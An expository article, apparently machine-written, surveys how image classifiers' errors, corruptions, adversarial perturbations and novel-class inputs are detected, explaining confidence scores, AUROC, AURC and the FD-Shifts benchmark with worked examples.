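# Detecting natural image corruptions and adversarial perturbations in image classifiers

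## The inputs a classifier gets wrong and the three fields that detect them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as dog, cat or horse. Most classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. On its own, a trained classifier assigns a class to any image of the right size, so it would label even a bicycle as a dog, a cat or a horse. A detector is an addition to the classifier that identifies images whose classifications should not be trusted. Some detectors are only a line or two of arithmetic on the classifier's outputs.

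The need to detect errors is clearest where mistakes do serious harm. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fire-detection system, which has to recognise smoke, avoid false alarms over fog and steam, and withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Three research fields work on that last ability, and they mostly test on different images.

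### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three brightness values per pixel. The layers of the network transform that grid step by step until a few hundred or a few thousand numbers remain, which engineers call features. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write the remaining steps compactly. If φ(x) stands for the features of image x, the last layer multiplies them by a table of weights W and adds an offset b:

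z(x) = W φ(x) + b

The result is one number per class, and these numbers are the logits. A logit can have any size and either sign, so the classifier next applies the softmax function, which makes all the values positive and makes them add up to one. For class k:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The label is the class with the largest p_k.

Suppose a clear photograph of a dog produces logits of 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the classifier labels the image a dog. The largest probability, 93.6%, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the simplest measure of the classifier's confidence. The gap between the two largest logits, here 3, is the logit margin.

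The MSP is a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is right, partly because the exponential function magnifies differences between logits. Raising the dog logit from 5 to 7, for example, raises the probability to 99.1%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it returned a digit with an average probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network's wrong answers had an average MSP of 80%.

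### One photograph, four inputs

Clean images like the photograph of the dog are the easy case, but the same CIFAR-10 network still mislabelled about 5% of ordinary test images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, call such errors inlier misclassifications. The image may lack the evidence needed to determine its class, or the model may fit poorly.

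Now put fog in front of the dog. Fog is a corruption, meaning a change to an image that nobody aimed at the classifier; noise, blur and JPEG compression are others. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, drew artificial fog over photographs, with a different cloud for every image, when they built the ImageNet-C test set. The correct label is still dog. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, define as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, that leaves P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, as it was. The term reaches well beyond corruptions. Jaeger and colleagues also count images from an unfamiliar medical scanner, and breeds of a known animal that the training photographs lacked. (The definition strains when the fog is so thick that nobody could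 name the animal.)

In the third case someone alters the photograph on purpose. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes to make a particular classifier give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe. Let J be the cost that training tries to make small, which is high when the classifier is wrong. For each input value, find out whether raising or lowering it increases J, then move it in that direction by a fixed amount ε:

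η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and η for the perturbation. With ε at 0.007, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale, the perturbation changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small changes to the number of inputs. In a purely linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the recipe shifts the output by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If m is 0.01, changing each value by 0.007 moves the output by about 10.5, more than three times the dog's margin in the example above. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out because its changes don't push the output in a consistent direction. That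 consistency, much more than size, distinguishes an attack from a corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that corruption tests measure average accuracy over the corruptions that may occur in camera images, while adversarial tests measure accuracy under the worst small change that anyone can find.

The perturbed photograph still shows a dog, so it is also covariate shift by the definition above, which applies whether or not the change was deliberate. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists adversarial examples under covariate shift.

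Finally, if a fox replaces the dog, the picture becomes a novel-class image. It belongs to none of the classes in the training set, so every label the classifier can give it is wrong. Researchers also call this semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as two independent axes. An image can show both shifts, as a photo of a fox in fog does. The paper describes a practical use for detecting each one. A semantic shift detector could flag a bicycle as an unknown concept, while a covariate shift detector could warn that night has fallen and that familiar objects have become harder to classify.

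### What a detector adds

A detector consists of a score and a threshold, and someone has to decide what to do with the result. Jaeger and colleagues give the general rule: compute a confidence score g(x), return the classifier's answer if g(x) is at least the threshold τ, and otherwise filter the image out. The table applies this rule to the four photographs, with the MSP as the score and 70% as the threshold. The logits are invented.

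| Photograph | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | Label | MSP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 5, 2, 1 | dog | 93.6% | accepted |
| Fogged dog | 2.5, 2, 1 | dog | 54.7% | flagged |
| Perturbed dog | 1, 6, 2 | cat | 97.6% | accepted |
| Fox | 4, 3, 0.5 | dog | 71.5% | accepted |

This detector flags only one image, which the classifier got right. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the detector is meant to flag, which the next section covers. A higher threshold would also catch the fox, but no threshold on this score can catch the perturbed dog without also rejecting the clean one.

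A system may respond to a flagged image by rejecting it, asking a person or taking another photograph. The right response depends on the cause. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists denoising the input, discarding it and retraining the model as responses to different shifts. A system can also use two scores in sequence. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the system compares the first score with a threshold to decide whether the image resembles the training data, then compares the second score with another threshold to decide whether to trust the label.

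Detecting a bad input is a different task from classifying it correctly. A robust classifier still labels a dog "dog" when the image is foggy or adversarially perturbed, whereas a detector flags the image without changing the label. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between defences, which aim to predict the correct label, and detectors, which aim to reject the image. If the image shows a fox and the classifier has no fox class, only detection is possible, because none of the classifier's labels is correct.

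Robustness also tends to be incomplete. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, and its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the ones it still got wrong was 81.4%, so a detector that relies on low confidence would have missed many of them.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting attacked images is not much easier than classifying them correctly, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels a clean image, and for every altered version within distance ε it either rejects the image or still gives the right label. Then one can build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2. When the detector rejects an attacked image,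 the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within that range. The label is right because any image the search finds is within ε of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label.

This search is impractically slow for a neural network, so the theorem does not provide a working classifier, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The theorem covers only the worst case within a set distance of an image, so it does not apply to foggy images or pictures of foxes.

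### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the share of positives detected against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the AUROC more simply as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and below 0.5 negatives tend to score higher than positives.

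For example, a detector might give four bad images (the positives) suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and four good ones scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. That makes 16 pairs of one bad and one good image. The bad image has the higher score in 12 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of the positives, which here are the bad images. With only four bad images, reaching 95% requires detecting all of them, so the lowest-scoring one alone sets the threshold, at 0.2. Two of the four good images score at least 0.2, so FPR95 is 50%.

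Papers differ on which class they call positive. Swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores changes FPR95 but not AUROC. If the good images are positive, the detector must accept every image scoring up to 0.8 to keep them all, which lets through three of the four bad ones. FPR95 is then 75%, compared with 50% for the same scores when the bad images are positive.

### Three fields

| Field | Its question about an image | Usual test images | Opponent |
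|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-example detection | Did someone alter it to fool this classifier? | Clean images and attacked copies | Assumed |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Does it come from the distribution of the training data? | Images from the training dataset and from other datasets | None |
| Predictive uncertainty | How likely is the label to be wrong? | Unused images from the training dataset | None |

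In the first field, the main variable is how much the attacker knows. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows its type but not its details, and one who knows everything about it and designs the attack accordingly. They compared eight detectors on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and two digit datasets.

In practice, OOD detection means detecting novel classes, though the term could cover any departure from the training data. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the standard evaluation for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which uses "near" test sets with similar but unseen classes, such as CIFAR-100, and "far" test sets, such as handwritten digits or textures. The measure is AUROC or FPR95.

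Predictive uncertainty is the loosest of the three labels. It covers both misclassification detection, which ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones, and selective classification, which lets the classifier abstain. Jaeger and colleagues count these two as separate fields. The fields also overlap, and *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), for example, tests its measures on abstention, misclassified images and OOD images.

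The fogged dog doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Researchers have built many collections of corrupted and otherwise shifted images, but they built them to test whether classifiers stay accurate. Jaeger and colleagues reviewed the work on detecting failures and found that almost none of it had been tested on such images, apart from a few studies of uncertainty and abstention.

### How the fields grew apart

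OOD detection grew out of novelty detection and open-set recognition, as *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) recounts. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces its present name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline paper, which appeared at a conference in 2017. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to treat misclassified images and images from outside the training distribution as one problem, using the MSP to detect both. On CIFAR-10, the MSP separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.93, and CIFAR-10 test images from a mix of scene photographs and random noise with an AUROC of 0.96. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, the AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.90.

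Hendrycks and Gimpel left attacks to a companion paper, *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016). They found that softmax outputs could be used to detect an attack that stopped once the wrong class had reached about 50%. They then modified the attack to imitate the softmax outputs of clean images. In one setting it succeeded 83% of the time, but the average change to the image had to be about three times as large. An opponent who adapts to the detector poses a different kind of problem, which is a fair reason for a separate field.

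A comparable reason for the split between the other two fields is harder to find. In 2017, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, by Liang, Li and Srikant, already treated the baseline as a method for detecting OOD images and tried to improve on it for that task. Differences in evaluation then helped keep the groups separate. Jaeger and colleagues point out that work on uncertainty often uses measures that only accept probabilities, which excludes other kinds of scores. In misclassification detection, a method that alters the classifier also changes which images it gets wrong, so each such method ends up with its own test set. OOD detection evaluates a score by whether the image came from another dataset, regardless of the label the classifier gave it.

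Some researchers have tried to reunite the three fields. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) covers OOD and adversarial inputs together, and Li and colleagues have proposed joint measures for OOD images and misclassifications. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) built one score for all three problems because, they write, the literature still often studies them separately. Jaeger and colleagues had tried OOD methods on ordinary misclassifications three years earlier, so Capelli and colleagues go too far when they say that nobody had ever done so. Jaeger and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested beat the MSP across a realistic range of failures, and in October 2026 Shin and Kim still described the MSP as the standard baseline for predicting a classifier's errors.

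## Deciding what the detector should flag

The example detector in the previous section flagged the foggy image of a dog, which the classifier had labelled correctly. This counts as a hit if the detector is meant to flag fog, but as a false alarm if it is meant to flag only wrongly labelled images. Measuring how good a detector is therefore requires first choosing its target, the set of images it should flag.

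Most research uses one of four targets. A detector of any shift should flag every image that departs from the training data. A novel-class detector should flag only images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. An attack detector should flag images that someone altered to fool the classifier, whether or not the attempt worked. A failure detector should flag images that the classifier gets wrong. The table applies these targets to six images, for the same classifier of dogs, cats and horses.

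| Image | Any shift | Novel class | Attack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog, labelled "cat" | accept | accept | accept | flag |
| Fogged dog, labelled "dog" | flag | accept | accept | accept |
| Fogged dog, labelled "cat" | flag | accept | accept | flag |
| Attacked dog, labelled "dog" | flag | accept | flag | accept |
| Attacked dog, labelled "cat" | flag | accept | flag | flag |
| Fox, labelled "dog" | flag | flag | accept | flag |

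Each of these images should be flagged under at least one target and would be a false alarm under at least one other. Suppose a detector flags both fogged dogs and the fox. If the target is any shift, it catches three of the five shifted images and raises no false alarms. If the target is failure, it catches two of the four failures and raises one false alarm. If the target is novel classes, it catches the fox but raises two false alarms. If the target is attacks, it misses both and raises three false alarms.

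With real images, the MSP is also better at detecting a classifier's mistakes than at detecting novel classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 photographs from 637 classes that are missing from the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. They mixed these with the corrupted images of ImageNet-C and computed the MSP with 13 different classifiers. The average AUROC for detecting novel classes was 0.555, where guessing would score 0.5. It rose to 0.808 when they relabelled the same images by whether the classifier had got them right.

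The target can also change which score performs better. On uncorrupted ImageNet photographs mixed with the novel-class ones, the largest logit was better than the MSP at detecting novel classes (0.805 to 0.798) but worse at detecting failures (0.841 to 0.869). Every novel-class image is also a failure, and the two scores ranked those images almost identically. The largest logit did better on novel classes because it gave higher confidence to ordinary images that the classifier had mislabelled, which a novel-class detector should accept but a failure detector should flag.

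### Novel classes and the full-spectrum convention

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) found that earlier tests either left out images with a covariate shift, such as fog, or counted them as out-of-distribution (OOD). They objected that machine learning aims to produce classifiers that cope with such changes. They proposed full-spectrum detection, in which the detector flags images of novel classes and accepts images of known classes even if their appearance has shifted, such as a dog in fog.

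One of the three benchmarks uses chest X-rays. The training images come from a single source, and X-rays from other hospitals count as in-distribution. The near OOD images are bone X-rays and CT scans, and the far OOD images include handwritten digits and small photographs of objects.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) brought the convention to ImageNet. It added 10,000 ImageNet-C images, spread evenly over 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, to the images that a detector should accept. It also added ImageNet-R, which contains changes of style, and ImageNet-V2, a fresh sample of photographs. Most OOD detectors do considerably worse on such tests, as the section on distance-based scores describes.

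Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for not flagging a shifted image of a known class. First, a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. Second, many systems withhold the label of a flagged image, so flagging blur can discard a correct label. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same convention, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle these images.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a standard ImageNet classifier labelled 76% of the ordinary test images correctly, but only 54% when shifted images were added to the set. A perfect full-spectrum detector would flag new kinds of object but accept every image in this combined set, including the 46% with wrong labels, so it would be a poor guide to which labels to trust.

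The line between a novel class and a covariate shift is also less clear than the convention implies. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine a classifier that knows only dogs and vehicles. It may have learned to tell animals from vehicles. A cat would then arguably be a covariate shift, an unfamiliar animal rather than a new class. They removed such classes from their dataset, along with pairs such as violin and viola that people can hardly tell apart in photographs. This took 20 hours of manual selection and six of review. Someone deploying a novel-class detector will encounter the same ambiguous cases and can't remove them.

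### The case for failure as the target

Researchers who study OOD detection, misclassification, abstention or uncertainty mostly say they want to catch a classifier's errors in use. Jaeger and colleagues start from this goal and argue that current tests fall into three pitfalls that prevent anyone from knowing whether a method meets it. They derive a requirement from each pitfall.

The most basic pitfall is testing for something other than errors. In OOD detection, researchers give each test image an outlier label, which records whether it came from outside the training distribution. Jaeger and colleagues replace this with a failure label, which compares the classifier's answer ŷ with the correct class y:

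y_f = 1 if ŷ ≠ y, and 0 if ŷ = y

A novel-class image always has a failure label of 1. For covariate shifts, the failure label settles a question that the outlier label leaves to taste. Nobody can say exactly how much fog turns a dog into an outlier, but anyone who knows that the picture shows a dog can check whether the classifier said "dog". The requirement is that if a detector exists to catch a particular classifier's errors, researchers should evaluate it on those errors. (Jaeger and colleagues make an exception for anomaly detection, where there is often no classifier and so no errors to catch.)

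Jaeger and colleagues' second complaint is that each field tests on a narrow range of images. Some OOD researchers have moved to "near" novel classes because these seem more realistic. Jaeger and colleagues reply that foggy images and unfamiliar breeds are nearer still, and that OOD researchers don't test on them. They require a varied set of realistic shifts, like those that already exist for measuring robustness.

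The remaining pitfall is that the fields use incompatible measures, some of which can improve when the classifier gets worse. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with three detection methods for a classifier of apes and bears. All three produce identical confidence scores, but one made the classifier less accurate during training. Because the extra errors are easy to detect, that method gets the best AUROC for detecting errors. Comparing methods therefore requires a single measure that works for any confidence score and also accounts for the classifier's accuracy.

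### AURC

The measure that Jaeger and colleagues chose is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed it for classifiers that can abstain. Coverage is the share of images that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among the accepted images. To compute the AURC, sort the n test images from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, work out the risk after each, and take the average:

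AURC = (1/n) · Σ R_k, for k from 1 to n

R_k = (number of errors among the k most confident images) / k

Suppose a classifier labels five images, and in order of falling confidence its answers are right, right, wrong, right, wrong.

| Images accepted | Latest answer | Errors so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
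| 5 | wrong | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The risks add up to 0.983, and dividing by five gives an AURC of 0.197. The best order puts both errors last, which gives risks of 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.4 and an AURC of 0.13. With both errors first, the AURC is 0.713. Unless the classifier makes no errors, even the best order can't bring the AURC to zero, because the average includes the case where the system accepts every input.

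The curve can be steep on real data. Geifman and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier with the MSP as its score. They found a risk of about 29% when it answered for every image and about 6% when it answered only for the half it was most confident about.

AURC improves when a method sorts the errors better and also when it makes the classifier more accurate. Jaeger and colleagues wanted one number to capture both effects, and they use ConfidNet as an example. ConfidNet is an add-on network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Its inventors reported a better AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a dropout version of the MSP. The dropout version runs the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off, then takes the MSP of the averaged softmax outputs. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced the AUROC result,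 but they also found that dropout made the classifier more accurate and that the dropout version had the better AURC on both datasets.

To remove the effect of accuracy when comparing scores across classifiers, Geifman and colleagues subtract the best possible AURC for the same number of errors. In the five-image example, this leaves 0.197 − 0.13, or 0.067. Shin and Kim use this excess AURC as their main measure for the same reason. However, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which excess AURC still depended on the classifier's accuracy.

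AURC values from different papers are not always comparable, because papers calculate the area in different ways. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the plain average above. Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.157 for the same five images. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) also uses straight lines but divides the area by the width of the coverage range, which gives 0.196. The differences are small with thousands of test images, but they matter for small medical datasets.

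### The FD-Shifts study

Jaeger and colleagues put their requirements into practice in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. It uses six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the house numbers of SVHN, wildlife photographs (iWildCam), microscope images of tissue (CAMELYON-17), and ImageNet photographs grouped into broad categories (BREEDS). Each has a test set of ordinary images, and the shifts vary between datasets:

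- For corruptions, they applied the 15 types from Hendrycks and Dietterich at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
- For sub-class shifts, they used unfamiliar varieties of a known class, such as new breeds, or images from a new source, such as another hospital.
- For new classes, they either held out some of a dataset's own classes or brought in images from another dataset.

None of the shifts is an adversarial perturbation, and attacks do not appear in the paper's own list of failure sources.

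They compared 12 scores on convolutional networks (the older standard design for image classifiers) and nine on a vision transformer (a newer design) pretrained on ImageNet. The scores came from all the fields under discussion and included the MSP, the entropy of the softmax output, several dropout versions that average over 50 runs, ConfidNet, and DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier with an extra output for abstaining. The scores from OOD detection included a learned confidence score by DeVries and Taylor, the largest logit, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

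The table gives some of the results for CIFAR-100, as AURC multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better.

| Classifier and score | Ordinary images | Sub-class shift | Corruptions | New classes (CIFAR-10) | New classes (Tiny ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MSP | 70.2 | 230 | 289 | 312 | 321 |
| Convolutional, MSP with dropout | 67.0 | 217 | 269 | 311 | 318 |
| Convolutional, ConfidNet | 72.7 | 232 | 290 | 321 | 285 |
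| Convolutional, largest logit | 87.6 | 233 | 312 | 318 | 270 |
| Transformer, MSP | 14.2 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 238 | 255 |
| Transformer, largest logit | 23.5 | 86.1 | 79.0 | 226 | 253 |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 21.4 | 158 | 83.4 | 219 | 222 |

Jaeger and colleagues left known-class images that the classifier got wrong out of the new-class columns. Standard OOD tests count accepting those images as correct, and counting it as a mistake would have made it harder to compare how scores handle new classes.

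The pattern in this table held fairly well across the study. On ordinary images, corruptions and sub-class shifts, either the plain MSP or its dropout version was the best score or close to it. OOD scores led only on new classes, and mainly on those that looked very different from the training images. Jaeger and colleagues therefore judged softmax confidence the best overall. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky later tested nine scores on ImageNet and found a similar result, with the MSP the best failure detector in all five comparisons.

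The conclusion needs some qualification because it gives softmax confidence two entries, plain MSP and a dropout version, and the better one is not always obvious in advance. On tissue images from a new source, the transformer scored 62.5 with plain MSP and 304 with the dropout version. With the convolutional network, ConfidNet beat both versions on tissue images. Jaeger and colleagues also say that OOD scores lose their advantage when new classes resemble the known ones, with a single exception. Their table shows better results for the Mahalanobis distance than this suggests. With the transformer, it was the best score on three of the four such tests, though it was the worst by a wide margin on the fourth, which used wildlife photographs.

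The choice of classifier often mattered more than the choice of score. Switching from the convolutional network to the transformer cut the MSP's AURC on ordinary CIFAR-100 images from 70.2 to 14.2. Most of that improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 73% to 92%, while the AUROC for detecting errors rose only from 0.873 to 0.903.

The mutual information score showed no advantage on new classes, although researchers would commonly expect one. They often distinguish uncertainty due to ambiguous images from uncertainty due to gaps in what the model has learned, and expect different scores to respond to each.

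Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding error can make the MSP worse at detecting misclassified images. When the classifier is very confident, softmax rounds the top probability to exactly 1, so many images get the same score and can't be ranked against each other. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.949 in 64-bit precision, 0.859 in the usual 32-bit and 0.693 in 16-bit. They recommend converting the logits to 64-bit before the softmax, or scaling them down by a constant. A published comparison that did neither may have made the MSP look worse than it is.

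Traub and colleagues, including three of the four researchers who worked on FD-Shifts, have since argued that AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. For five images with one error, the AURC is 0.457 if the error is ranked most confident. Moving the error to second place reduces the AURC by 0.2, while moving it from fourth place to last reduces it by only 0.05.

Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images instead of by the number accepted. Each step down the ranking then counts the same, 0.04 in this example. The AUGRC is also easier to interpret, because it is the chance that an image is both misclassified and accepted, averaged over thresholds. When Traub and colleagues used it to rank 13 scores on the six FD-Shifts datasets, the top three differed from those under AURC on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a dropout score had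 ranked above DeepGamblers under AURC, although DeepGamblers had the more accurate classifier and sorted its errors better. A few very confident errors out of 446 caused this, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

Since softmax confidence works best on known classes and other scores work better on some new ones, a system could use both. Li and colleagues extend AURC to a pair of scores with separate thresholds. They use the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, so adding a second score cannot make the result worse. The result is therefore an upper limit on performance, which a system with fixed thresholds may not reach.

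The absence of attacks from FD-Shifts is a more serious gap. Under the failure label, a successful attack is an error like any other, and nothing in Jaeger and colleagues' argument excludes it. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that leaves the classifier highly confident. The perturbed dog in the previous section, for example, had a higher MSP than the clean dog. The success of softmax confidence on FD-Shifts is therefore no evidence that it would catch attacks.

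### Reasons to flag an image that the classifier got right

Flagging the inputs that the classifier gets wrong is a sensible default, but it leaves out warnings that an operator might want. Suppose someone submits 200 altered photographs to a system that checks identity documents, and the classifier handles every one correctly. A perfect failure detector would flag none of them. The operator would still want to know about the attempts, because the attacker can keep adjusting the images and the next one may fool the classifier.

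A dirty lens can cause a similar problem without an attacker. As dust builds up on a camera, the pictures may get worse for weeks while the labels stay correct. That is the best time to clean the lens, but a failure detector won't flag anything until the errors begin. A detector of any shift could warn earlier.

A detector for image corruptions probably shouldn't rely on the classifier's confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that using class probabilities to detect covariate shift conflicts with making classifiers robust to it. Better classifiers stay more confident about a dog in light mist, so their confidence reveals less about the mist. The paper recommends choosing deliberately between robustness and detection, and suggests that robustness is preferable in many applications when the shift is mild.

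*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some severe covariate shifts make the task impossible even though the classes haven't changed. The best response is then to discard the prediction. The failure label handles these cases badly because a classifier with two equally common classes will guess right about half the time on unreadable images, and each lucky guess counts as a success that the detector should have accepted. Full-spectrum detection also handles them badly, since it accepts every image of a known class.

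### Matching the target to the use

Flagging likely classifier errors suits systems that can pass doubtful cases to a person. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a system in which a radiologist reviews the images with the most uncertain classifications. The radiologist's time is best spent on images that the classifier would get wrong, whatever made them difficult.

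Novel-class detection is more useful for collecting data and for classifiers that keep learning new categories. Staff who check flagged wildlife photographs for unfamiliar species don't want to sort through pictures of deer in fog. For this purpose, the detector should accept those pictures, as the full-spectrum convention does, even when the classifier has mislabelled the deer.

A detector that flags any shift is useful for maintaining cameras and scanners, and wherever people have checked the classifier only under particular conditions. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that the risks and remedies differ even among covariate shifts, so an alarm that identifies the kind of shift is more useful than one that only reports a shift. A detector that flags attacks is for systems that people have a reason to deceive, where the operator might block an account as well as reject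 an image.

Some systems need more than one target. A fire-detection camera needs a failure detector to flag classifications that may be wrong, and a shift detector to alert staff when the lens needs cleaning. Its designers should test the two separately, because a warning about dust that hasn't yet caused errors would count as a false alarm in a test of failure detection.

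## Scores based on the classifier's confidence

A trained classifier outputs a measure of its confidence with every label, so the simplest detection scores need no extra model and no examples of corrupted or adversarial images. They use only the classifier's logits and probabilities, either from one run or averaged over several.

### Scores from one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of an image through the network. Three scores need only the pass that produces the label:

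MSP = max_k p_k

margin = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest logits. H is the predictive entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes are equally likely. A detector flags an image when the MSP or the margin is low, or when the entropy is high.

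If a classifier gives a clean photograph of a dog logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse, the MSP is 0.67, the margin is 1 and the entropy is 0.83, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. The three scores usually agree about which images are doubtful, but they can differ.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 8, 0 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.37 |
| B | 10, 8, 8 | 0.79 | 2 | 0.67 |
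| C | 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.58 |

The margin doesn't depend on the third class, so it is the same for A and B. The MSP and the entropy rank B and C in opposite orders, with B safer under the MSP. On real data the choice between MSP and entropy often matters little. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured how far the softmax output was from a uniform distribution, which is close to using entropy, and the AUROCs were highly correlated with those of the MSP.

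The margin is computed without the softmax, so for very confident classifiers it can still rank images whose MSPs all round to exactly 1.

### Scores from several forward passes

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step. Engineers normally disable it once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, following Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, who showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference. A Bayesian model keeps a whole range of plausible weights instead of a single best set, and each pass with dropout acts as a sample from that range. To score an image, average the probabilities over T such passes:

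p̄ = (1/T) Σ_t p_t

The score is then the MSP or the entropy of p̄.

A deep ensemble takes the same average over separate networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained each network on the whole training set, with different random starting weights and image order. They recommend five networks. They also tried training each network on a random resample of the training data, as is common with decision trees, but this made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training images.

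| Score | Networks to train and store | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, margin or entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1, with dropout | T |
| Deep ensemble | M | M |

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used 128 passes for dropout and ten networks for their ensembles, but found diminishing returns beyond about five passes or networks when they varied these numbers. Even five passes per image is a lot for a camera that has to classify every frame. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends comparing methods at equal compute where possible, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes with training several networks instead of one.

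Some designs are intended to give the same benefit with less computation. The software library *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) includes packed ensembles, which fit several small subnetworks into one network so that they share computation. *GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) trained a network to estimate the strength of the evidence for each class in a single pass. When the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN house numbers as novel images, its AUROC was 0.951, compared with 0.893 for an earlier single-pass method.

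### Ambiguous images and missing training data

A classifier may be unsure because the image is ambiguous, as when a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data won't remove it. A classifier may also have epistemic uncertainty because its training data included too few similar images, and adding more of them would reduce it.

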